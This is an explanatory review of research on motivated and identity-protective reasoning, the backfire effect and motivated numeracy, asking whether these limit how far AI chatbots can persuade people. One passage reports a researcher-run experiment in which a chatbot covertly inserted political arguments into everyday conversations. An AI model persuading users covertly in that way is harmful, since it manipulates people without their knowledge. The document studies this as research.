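# Does identity-protective reasoning limit how far AI can persuade people?

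## What is identity-protective reasoning, and what would it mean for persuasion to saturate?

Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence to protect beliefs that mark a person as a member of a group they value. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion influences a person's thinking alongside the wish to be accurate. Psychologists and legal scholars developed the two ideas to explain why people still disagree about facts, such as the causes of climate change or the effect of gun laws on crime, long after much evidence has accumulated. The ideas now also matter for understanding how far AI chatbots, which have become very good at changing people's minds, can persuade people. If group loyalty limits what any persuader can do, it limits both the harm chatbots could do to public opinion and the good they could do by correcting false beliefs.

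Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, gave the standard illustration in *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012). Suppose a barber in a rural South Carolina town has read the climate science and finds it convincing. Kahan thinks that if the barber asked his customers to sign a petition urging Congress to act, he would soon be out of a job, like his former congressman, Bob Inglis. Inglis was a Republican who reversed his position on climate change, and WBUR's *Ex-U.S. Rep. Inglis Gets JFK Courage Award For Climate Stance* (2015) reported that the reversal helped cost him his seat.

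The barber gains nothing by being right about the climate. His driving and his vote make no measurable difference to it, so an error on the subject harms neither him nor anyone he cares about. But dissent can lose him friends and customers. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) uses "expressive utility" to mean what people get out of beliefs that show their loyalties. If that is all a belief about the climate will ever bring the barber, it is sensible for him to believe what his neighbours believe. But it does serious harm when everyone does the same, because a democracy then fails to agree on facts it needs for its decisions.

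One objection is that the barber could accept the science and keep quiet. Kahan answers this most fully in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), where he argues that beliefs dispose people to act in ways that reveal whose side they are on. People around them judge them by those actions, so sincerely holding the local view is safer than faking it. The objection still has some force for chatbots, because no neighbour sees a private conversation with one, and a barber who changes his mind there faces no social penalty until he speaks up.

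### From Kunda to Kahan

The modern idea of motivated reasoning owes most to the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Her 1990 paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to think harder and use the methods they consider best, from directional goals, which lead them to search their memory for support for the conclusion they want. Kunda also argued that people with directional goals try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and that they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." Strong arguments can therefore make them accept a conclusion they don't want.

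Kunda's examples include students who want to believe that they will do well academically. Kahan, drawing on work by other social psychologists, narrowed the goal to protecting a person's standing in a group that shares their values. He also predicted that people who reason well would be more divided by party than people who reason badly, because they are better at rebutting counterarguments and at seeing what evidence implies for their side. Researchers still dispute whether people reason this way.

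In both versions the believer can be persuaded, but they suggest different things about a very capable persuader. In Kunda's version, a persuader who can rebut each justification as it comes up should eventually succeed. In Kahan's, a clever believer keeps producing new justifications, so the outcome depends on whether the believer runs out of justifications before the persuader runs out of rebuttals.

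Identity-protective reasoning is also easy to mistake for plain stubbornness. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, separates them with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what a person thought before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much better the evidence fits the claim than the alternative. Kahan imagines a study with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of human-caused warming. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%, and ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1, or 1%, and ends at 0.03 to 1, or 3%. Rita gave the study exactly the same weight as Daphne did, even though she seems impossible to persuade. Her probability rose less because she started with much lower odds.

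Reasoning is biased when something other than the quality of the evidence determines the likelihood ratio. In confirmation bias, people's existing beliefs determine it, so they discount a study because it disagrees with them. In identity-protective reasoning, it depends on how accepting the evidence would affect their standing in their group. The two usually look alike because the group shaped the existing beliefs, but they predict different responses when the meaning of the evidence changes. For example, a free-market climate sceptic might be told that the remedy for warming could be a new technology rather than a limit on emissions. His prior belief has not changed, so confirmation bias predicts that he will rate the evidence as he did before. Identity-protective reasoning predicts that he will rate it more highly, because accepting it now threatens his identity less.

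### The worry and the reassurance

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (the post appears in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). His forecast has come true for written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policy issues and been paid to research them. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a scale from 0 to 100.

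The reassurance is that even a good argument does little to change a belief that a person does not hold because of arguments. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Kahan argues that supplying people with correct information is not enough once a position on a fact has come to signal group membership. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that scholars have widely taken this view of conspiracy theories, treating them as products of motivated reasoning or as signals of group loyalty that no brief presentation of counterevidence could durably change. Their own experiments with chatbots point the other way.

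Even if the reassurance is right, it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Kahan thinks people more readily accept misinformation that flatters their group, and then resist corrections to it. So identity would hold back a chatbot that argued against the barber's side, but not one that pushed him further in the direction he already leaned. Identity also wouldn't protect people from being persuaded about most facts, because most facts don't signal which group someone belongs to. Kahan's example in 2012 was mobile-phone radiation, which people with very different values agreed was harmless.

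### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants read a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. In a field experiment, researchers randomise what happens to people going about their ordinary activities. In both, the persuasive effect is the average difference between people randomly assigned to persuasion and people randomly assigned to a control.

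Suppose 1,000 people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for the policy, and their average rises to 52. The other half chat with it about holidays, and their average rises to 43. The persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points, not the first group's full 12-point rise. If the averages a month later are 46 and 43, then 3 of the 9 points remain, so retention is one third.

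A control group matters most when researchers choose participants based on their opinions. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. Some of those people will have given an unusually high rating the first time and would have given a lower one the second time, whatever happened in between. To rule this out, the researchers had a control group talk with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

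To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the sample. With an SD of 30, the 9 points above come to 0.3 SD. The choice of unit can change how alarming a result sounds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued openly against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or about half a step (0.49) on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a ballot, with neutral answers counting as votes against, the same conversation shifted 21% of the vote. This figure is so large partly because a small move from neutral to mild support counts as a whole vote gained.

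Averages measured in points can also mislead. The same evidence moves Daphne by 27 percentage points and Rita by 2. A study that compared them on a 0 to 100 scale could easily report that Republicans resist evidence, even though neither of them did.

### Four limits that people run together

Writers who expect persuasion to level off may mean any of four things: that people will not give up beliefs tied to their group, that each improvement in a persuader's skill adds less than the last, that repeated persuasion stops working, or that the persuasion never reaches people at all. Several of these are forms of saturation, a point beyond which more capability, exposure or time adds little or no further belief change. The opposite is compounding, where earlier persuasion makes later persuasion more effective, so total belief change grows faster than the number of exposures.

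The identity limit is a testable version of the reassuring idea that identity-protective reasoning limits persuasion. It holds if a persuader who changes people's views on ordinary topics can't change them on topics that mark their group, or pushes them the other way (the backfire effect). Parallel updating, in which people with opposed views read the same evidence and shift in the same direction by similar amounts, counts against it. A smaller effect among committed partisans is weak evidence for either side, because people who start out nearly certain can shift less without any bias, and people near the end of a response scale may have no room to move.

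A limit on capability is a limit on how much more persuasive AI becomes as models improve. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 written messages from 24 language models on nearly 26,000 people and found sharply diminishing returns, with the largest models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a ceiling, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied live conversations and estimated a gain of 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. If that pattern held, each further point would take far more computing power than the one before, but persuasion would keep rising. Persuasion would saturate only if each tenfold increase brought clearly less than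 the last, until the gain was close to nothing. This could happen without identity playing any part, for example if Democrats and Republicans both moved ten points whether the model was mediocre or brilliant. Identity could also limit persuasion on some topics without general saturation, for example if better models kept becoming more persuasive about rents and road tolls but beliefs about climate change didn't move.

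In the example above, a second conversation making the same case to the same person might add another 9 points, which would be simple addition, or only 4, which would be a sign of saturation. It might also add 12, which would be compounding and could happen if people came to trust a familiar chatbot or if accepting one claim made the next more plausible. Saturation of this kind can happen without prejudice. In Kahan's imaginary sample, Ron, another Republican, had read the climate study before the experiment and had already adjusted his view. When he reads it again, its likelihood ratio for him is 1, so he correctly stays at 9%.

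Forgetting can also produce a plateau. If every conversation adds 9 points and only a third of the accumulated change survives until the next one, the total after each conversation runs 9, 12, 13, 13.3, and never passes 13.5, even though each conversation works as well as the first. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the same people after several exposures and compare them with a control group, and such studies are rare. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly for eight weeks while a chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into their everyday conversations, and found no clear growth in the effect. But the subject came up in only two or three conversations per person on average, so this was a weak test of repetition.

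Their experiment is much more informative about reach. The researchers instructed the chatbot to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally. Partway through, they added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings, but 40% of the people assigned to this stealth persuasion still never saw basic income mentioned. The eight weeks moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation on people from the same pool. People who are easy to persuade can therefore still be hard to reach. A reach limit appears as a gap between the effect when a study guarantees the conversation and the effect when people are left to themselves. The limit would disappear if this gap closed, which could happen without any change in human psychology, because the limit depends on what people choose to talk about and how companies build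 their products.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and it appeals across party lines, so the small stealth effect is not evidence that loyalties protected anyone from persuasion. Only experiments on subjects that touch people's identity can settle whether people resist persuasion on those subjects.

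## Do corrections that threaten people's identity backfire?

Corrections that threaten people's identity seem to backfire rarely. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) popularised the idea that correcting a political falsehood can strengthen people's belief in it, but its experiments were small, and researchers who later ran much larger ones found almost no such effect. If backfire were common, a chatbot that tried to correct a political falsehood would strengthen belief in it, and a more skilful chatbot might strengthen it further.

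### The experiments on Iraq's weapons

In the autumn of 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article. It reported a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the article then described the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation that had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and no active programme to make them, when the United States invaded in 2003. All the students then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

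On average the correction made no difference. But among the 33 conservatives, agreement with the false statement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people argue in their heads against unwelcome facts, and that those who argue hard enough end up with more reasons for their belief in mind than they started with.

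The result comes from only 33 people. On their podcast *Normal Curves*, the statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo discussed Sainani's reanalysis of the raw data, which Nyhan had put on his website. She found that most of the effect came from ten students who called themselves "conservative". The five who read the correction gave the false statement an average rating of 4.2, and the five who didn't gave it 2.8. Only four students called themselves "very conservative", and by chance all four were in the control group, so nobody knows how the correction would have affected them. Nyhan and Reifler also asked about beliefs only once, after the article. With only five people in each group, the students who read the correction may have believed in the weapons more firmly from the start.

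The wording of the statement may have mattered too. It claimed in part that Saddam had got rid of the weapons in time, so a student who already believed in them could take a report that Iraq had no stockpiles as support. In the spring of 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiment again on 197 students, with a simpler question and a more recent quotation from Bush. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the simpler question left less room for argument, that conservatives had come to care less about the war, or that they had followed the Bush administration in justifying it on other grounds. The correction still failed among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them, and Nyhan and Reifler admitted that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit."

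The 2006 study did find one case of backfire, on tax. Some students read that federal revenue had fallen after Bush's tax cuts. Among conservatives, 67% of those who read this agreed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 36% of those who didn't. This is better evidence than the Iraq result because it includes 60 conservatives, though it still comes from a single university. Nyhan and Reifler also corrected the false belief that Bush had banned stem cell research, which they expected liberals to hold. The correction worked on centrists and conservatives and had no clear effect on liberals, but it didn't backfire.

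### Larger tests

Nyhan and Reifler concluded only that corrections can sometimes strengthen a false belief in the group most likely to hold it. Journalists greatly overstated this finding. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that people often took the earlier paper to show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive.

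To learn which subjects produce backfire, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones on which they expected backfire. They corrected politicians from both parties, including Hillary Clinton on the number of jobs in solar power and Donald Trump on the unemployment rate. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they did this at the height of the presidential primaries and picked the most controversial people and statements they could find. None of the 52 issues produced reliable backfire. The first 36 produced one case, again on Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when Wood and Porter asked the question in simpler words.

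According to an account of the study that Collins quotes in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, participants changed their minds more when a correction suited their politics. Identity-protective reasoning would produce this difference, but so could honest differences in what people believed beforehand, as with Daphne and Rita in Kahan's example. The unwelcome corrections still moved people towards the truth.

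Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to test a correction of one of Trump's claims about crime. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate they supported. *Processing political misinformation* reports two more experiments that corrected statements by Trump, and neither produced a backfire. Nyhan now regards backfire as extremely rare. He adds that corrections have a moderate effect on average, though a smaller one on real political subjects, and that the published average may be too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

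People can accept a correction without changing the opinion it seems to undermine. Nyhan describes studies in which people took in an unwelcome fact and then blamed somebody else for it, or doubted the source. A Republican might accept that crime has fallen and still support a candidate who said it had risen. So studies that found no backfire on factual beliefs don't show how much a persuader could change votes or policy views by correcting facts alone.

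### How unreliable answers create false backfire

Backfire is rare, but several research teams reported it, partly because people's answers to survey questions vary from one day to the next even when nothing has changed their minds.

Suppose everyone in a study believes a false claim to the same degree, 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is vague, so on any given day each person is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. A correction then lowers everyone's true level of belief to 4. Three weeks later, each person is equally likely to answer 2, 4 or 6. One person in nine will have answered 3 the first time and 6 the second. If researchers count any rise of two points or more as backfire, they will report that the correction backfired on 11% of people, even though it lowered everyone's belief.

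The error grows if the researchers select a subgroup by its first answers. The people who first answered 3 will average 4 the second time because their first answers were low by chance and unlikely to be so low again. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes the correction seem to have strengthened their belief. Costello and colleagues used a control group to guard against it, and one would work here too.

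Suppose another group answers twice without seeing a correction. Each answer is still equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7, so a third of the group will give a second answer at least two points higher than their first. Only 11% of the corrected group did so, which shows that the correction helped.

Real data follow the same pattern. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked people how strongly they believed 21 false claims, showed corrections to half of them, and asked everyone again three weeks later. In the first experiment, with 388 people, for the average claim, 13% of the corrected group raised their belief by at least two points on an 11-point scale, compared with 24% of the group that saw no corrections. In the second, with 532 people, the figures were 14% and 25%. Such increases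 were not more common in the corrected group for any claim.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues also measured the reliability of each question, meaning how closely people's two answers agreed when they received no correction. Corrections seemed to backfire more often when the question was less reliable, with a correlation of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Differences in reliability therefore accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims. Corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important, to themselves or to society, or had believed strongly beforehand. In the second experiment, belief rose most often for the claims people had initially believed least, as regression to the mean predicts.

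Regression to the mean can't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. But unreliable answers also make the averages of small groups vary more by chance, so a researcher who examines enough of them will eventually find one in which the corrected people happened to believe the claim more. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and two co-authors fits this explanation. About half of the measures they examined were single questions, but these produced 81% of the reported backfires. Averaging several questions on the same subject would have cancelled out much of the noise.

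These results are better evidence about measurement than about identity. The 21 claims included some on politically charged subjects, such as the gender pay gap, but also one about whether Marmite contains meat. People can also care whether a claim is true without seeing it as a mark of belonging to a group, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues say the strength of identity still needs to be tested. They also point out that an answer may be unreliable because the person has no settled view, rather than because the question is badly written.

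### Parallel updating

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested whether evidence and argument backfire more generally. They started from a well-known 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive, and opponents more opposed. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reused the materials from that experiment but also varied the evidence. Some people read two studies finding deterrence, some read two finding the opposite, and others read a mixture or inconclusive results.

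The evidence moved both supporters and opponents of the death penalty by about one point, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the direction it supported. Supporters who read two studies against deterrence rated their belief in it at about 4.4 on average, and those who read two studies in favour rated it at about 5.4. For opponents, the averages were about 2.2 and 3.2. This is parallel updating, the subject of Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*.

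The gap between the two sides hardly changed. Opponents who had read only evidence of deterrence still believed in it less than supporters who had read only evidence against it. Yet both groups had taken the evidence into account, so continuing disagreement between people who have read the same studies is poor evidence that they resist persuasion. A campaign can also win a vote without closing the gap, by moving both sides a little in the same direction.

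In another experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage, then said what they thought the minimum should be. Compared with seeing one video from each side, seeing two in favour of a higher minimum raised the figure people gave by about $0.60 among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Seeing two against lowered it by about $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. The videos mentioned particular wages, which may have influenced the amounts people gave. But answers to a separate question, on whether people favoured an increase, also moved in the direction of the videos.

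Guess and Coppock's hardest test was on gun control. They ran it on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people within weeks of the June 2016 mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub, when Americans were arguing fiercely about guns. Evidence that gun laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Evidence in favour of the laws had no clear effect on either side, and neither kind of evidence clearly changed an index of views on specific policies. Many people may have resisted the evidence or already heard the arguments, but the evidence didn't backfire. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was a tiny shift in the gun policy index.

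The two sides didn't always move equally. Replacing two studies that found evidence against deterrence with two that found evidence for it raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among its supporters but only 0.23 among its opponents, though both groups' beliefs about deterrence changed equally. Identity could explain the difference, but so could moral conviction, since a person who thinks executions are wrong has no reason to support them just because they prevent crime.

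Even if people move towards the evidence on average, a minority may move away from it. That would make the answers of people who read the evidence more spread out than those of people who didn't. Guess and Coppock found no such widening on gun control or the death penalty. They found some on the minimum wage, which could mean either that a few people moved away from the evidence or that everyone moved towards it by different amounts. They also found no backfire among strong partisans, people with extreme views or people who cared most about the issue.

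### Where backfire might still occur

Guess and Coppock asked people to read and watch calm arguments in private. They thought backfire might still occur in settings where opponents routinely insult each other. Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu tested something close to this in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), using a language model to write arguments against each participant's position on the political issue that mattered most to them. Civil arguments didn't harden people's views, but vitriolic ones could. If this result holds up, backfire depends more on how a persuader treats people than on whether the subject involves their identity, so a chatbot that stays polite would almost entirely avoid it.

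A second argument for the backfire effect is about what people intend to do rather than what they believe. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting myths about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same with the flu vaccine in 2015. People might accept that one fear is groundless and then find another reason not to vaccinate, which would fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning well. But Haglin repeated the flu study in *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) and found no backfire.

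Most of the other cases involve climate change. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists several, including a study in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after reading about the effects of climate change on health, and another in which news of the scientific consensus backfired among strong believers in free markets. The paper models people as choosing what attitude to express by weighing what they privately think against what others around them seem to think. In this model, telling people about a social norm can push the attitude they express away from the norm. Such a shift would matter in politics, where people act on each other's stated opinions, but it wouldn't mean that the evidence had strengthened anyone's private belief.

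According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, every known backfire among people whose worldview was under threat came from an analysis of a subgroup, and the subgroups differed from study to study. This inconsistency is the main weakness of all these cases. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* replicated earlier research on climate messages and found that the messages seemed to weaken left-wing people's intention to behave in environmentally friendly ways. If identity caused backfire, the same groups should react against the same messages each time. Effects that appear in different groups look more like chance, although some of them may be real.

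Other harmful side effects have little to do with identity. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that, after watching short videos that taught them to recognise manipulation, some viewers became worse at recognising content that was not manipulative and more willing to share certain kinds of manipulative content. The effects were small. The researchers suspect that the videos contained too much theory, so viewers applied what they had learned to harmless content.

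### Why false beliefs last without backfire

Many false beliefs survive correction, which is puzzling if corrections usually work. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans, and 51% of Republicans, still said they believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Some of them may have answered to support their side rather than to report what they believed. Nyhan doubts that this explains much, because paying people for correct answers reduces such errors only modestly on the most prominent political disputes.

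His own explanation starts with the fact that the effects of corrections fade. Some last for weeks, and those in Swire-Thompson's experiments were still large after three. But people often drift back towards their earlier beliefs or ones that suit their party. Politicians and sympathetic media also keep repeating the false claim. For example, in April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to refute the myth that he was born abroad. Polls showed that more Americans then accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. It's unclear from the polls how much of the reversal came from forgetting and how much from politicians repeating the myth.

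Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% read the fact-check. A false belief can therefore persist even if everyone who reads the correction accepts it.

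Identity still matters in this account, but it influences people largely through those they trust. Political leaders attach a factual claim to a party, and their followers hear it repeatedly from their own side. Nyhan therefore wants fact-checkers to put more pressure on politicians. He cites a field experiment in which state legislators reminded that fact-checkers could damage their reputations later made fewer claims that others publicly challenged. He also notes that belief in the myth about Obama's birth seemed to decline after Trump disavowed it in 2016.

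Nyhan also wants more people to correct their own side. One of his examples, Bob Inglis, lost his seat after breaking with his party on climate change. Politicians who could do the most to correct their own voters may therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

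## Do people reason to protect their identity, or do they distrust the source?

People misread political evidence in favour of their own side, but most experiments can't show whether they do it to protect their identity or because of what they already believe and whom they trust. The failed replications of the backfire effect don't rule out identity protection. If evidence that should lower someone's belief by 20 points lowers it by only 5, it hasn't backfired, but identity may still have removed three quarters of its effect. To detect a bias like this, researchers need a task with a correct answer, so they can see who gets it wrong and when.

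### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan's best-known experiment uses such a task. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it meant. For some of them, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
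| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't use it. The rates have to be compared because many more people used the cream than went without it. Someone who looks only at the counts could easily conclude that the cream works, because 223 is by far the largest.

Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream seemed to help. In the political versions, the rows were cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns counted the cities where crime had risen or fallen. Each person saw only one version. Depending on the headings, the correct answer was either that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, which suited conservatives, or that it was more likely to fall, which suited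 liberals.

The problem is hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. Kahan and colleagues had also tested their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% found the right answer in the skin-cream versions, where politics made no meaningful difference, but only 57% did in the gun versions.

Politics also mattered more among people who were good with numbers. Among people who got three of the nine numeracy questions right, those whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those on the other side. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points.

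Kahan and colleagues think this happened because nearly everyone starts with the quick, wrong answer. If that answer suits their politics, they stop there. If it threatens their politics, they look again, and the numerate ones find the mistake. By their estimate, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to notice that crime had risen under the ban, but only 3 points more likely to notice that it had fallen. Among liberals, the gap was 32 points when the correct answer was welcome and 11 when it wasn't. If this is how people reason, a chatbot that offers more rigorous evidence on guns will mostly give its cleverest opponents more to criticize.

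The estimates are imprecise, however. The 20-point difference between the two partisan gaps has a margin of error of 16 points. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime than when it showed the ban lowering crime. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, an expectation shared across parties affected the answers about as much as partisanship did among the less numerate.

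### Do better reasoners polarise more?

Most attempts to replicate the numeracy effect have failed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people were biased towards their own side, but not that more numerate people were more biased. In an email to them, printed on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), Kahan complained that their sample differed from his in size and in how much its members varied in numeracy and ideology. His objection is reasonable, because a study can detect a gap that widens with numeracy only if it includes enough highly numerate people on both sides, and they are scarce.

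In Sweden, Emil Persson and colleagues ran a 2021 replication, registered in advance, as part of a larger research programme. They again found that people read a politically charged table less accurately than a neutral one, according to Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the replication's result on numeracy as mixed. Lind and colleagues ran another Swedish experiment, with a table about refugees and crime. About 69% of people read the table correctly when it agreed with their views and 51% when it didn't, but numeracy did not increase the bias.

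Stagnaro and colleagues answered Kahan's objection most directly. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as Kahan had, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether they welcomed the answer or not.

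On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the pattern was reversed, with a bias of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although this difference could be due to chance. Only about 470 people saw each topic, so Stagnaro and colleagues could have missed a numeracy effect confined to one topic. They are unlikely to have missed a general effect as large as the one Kahan reported.

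Among earlier replications by independent teams, they also counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. A more recent study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found that people judged evidence in line with their attitudes, and that more numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart. Its evidence on whether numeracy made people favour their own side was inconclusive.

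The numeracy effect did not replicate, which removes the main reason to think that intelligent people are especially hard to persuade with good evidence. The bias of about 9 points remains, but neither this experiment nor Kahan's shows what causes it.

### Harder scrutiny for unwelcome arguments

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave American students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and told them to put their feelings aside and be fair. The students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent longer reading the ones they disagreed with, largely to think of objections. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side. These habits were strongest among students who knew a lot about politics or held strong views, whose attitudes also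 tended to become more extreme.

The last finding seems to conflict with parallel updating, but Taber and Lodge compared the students' attitudes before and after the task and did not randomly assign students to read different arguments. Guess and Coppock varied the evidence at random and found that both sides moved towards the evidence they saw. People can object strongly to an argument and still give it some weight.

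People can also scrutinize a claim closely without being motivated to reject it. If a blood test gives a result that would normally be fatal, but the patient seems well, a doctor will repeat the test, though she wouldn't repeat one with a normal result. She does this because strange results are more often mistakes, not because she has any loyalty to the normal result. Taber and Lodge's students may have been protecting their side, or they may have scrutinized arguments that contradicted everything they knew about gun control for the same reason the doctor repeats the test.

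### Why the experiments can't isolate identity

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this ambiguity affects the two most common experimental designs. In the design they call outcome switching, which includes Kahan's gun tables, people read about identical methods that reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the party-cue design, people read identical information and are told that either their own party or the other one endorses it.

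Researchers assign people to these conditions at random, so the groups are alike at the start. But each treatment changes more than one thing. Swapping the headings on a gun table changes both whether a liberal likes the result and whether it fits what she already believed about guns. Changing the party label on a policy changes whether accepting it would be disloyal, and also gives the reader information about who is behind it and whether to trust them. Random assignment can therefore show that a treatment has an effect, but not which of these changes caused it.

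Economists and political scientists call this an identification problem, because the data are compatible with several causes. Even with 100,000 participants, researchers could measure the partisan gap almost exactly and still not know what caused it.

One response is to measure people's earlier beliefs and adjust for them statistically. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the effect of identity fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. People were a further 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they had already believed. The remaining effect of identity is the best evidence here that something besides prior belief influences people's answers. It isn't conclusive, because survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so adjusting for them doesn't remove all of the beliefs' influence. A person's party may also be related to other beliefs that the question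 missed.

Other experiments point more towards prior belief. For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave Americans tables of invented data on masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. They collected the answers in the last week of October 2020, days before a presidential election. Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well, whichever side the results favoured.

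The same participants made large errors on a question that neither party cared about. Some of them saw data on whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu, and 86% answered that it was, whatever the table showed. They had presumably heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19 and relied on that instead of working through the numbers. A shortcut like this could produce much of the bias on tables about guns, even if participants had no wish to defend their group.

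Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, compared the two explanations in one sample. They gave 1,000 people Kahan's tables and asked about their politics and whether they thought gun control reduces crime. More numerate people were more biased when Yu and Opfer sorted participants by their opinion on gun control, but not when they sorted them by politics.

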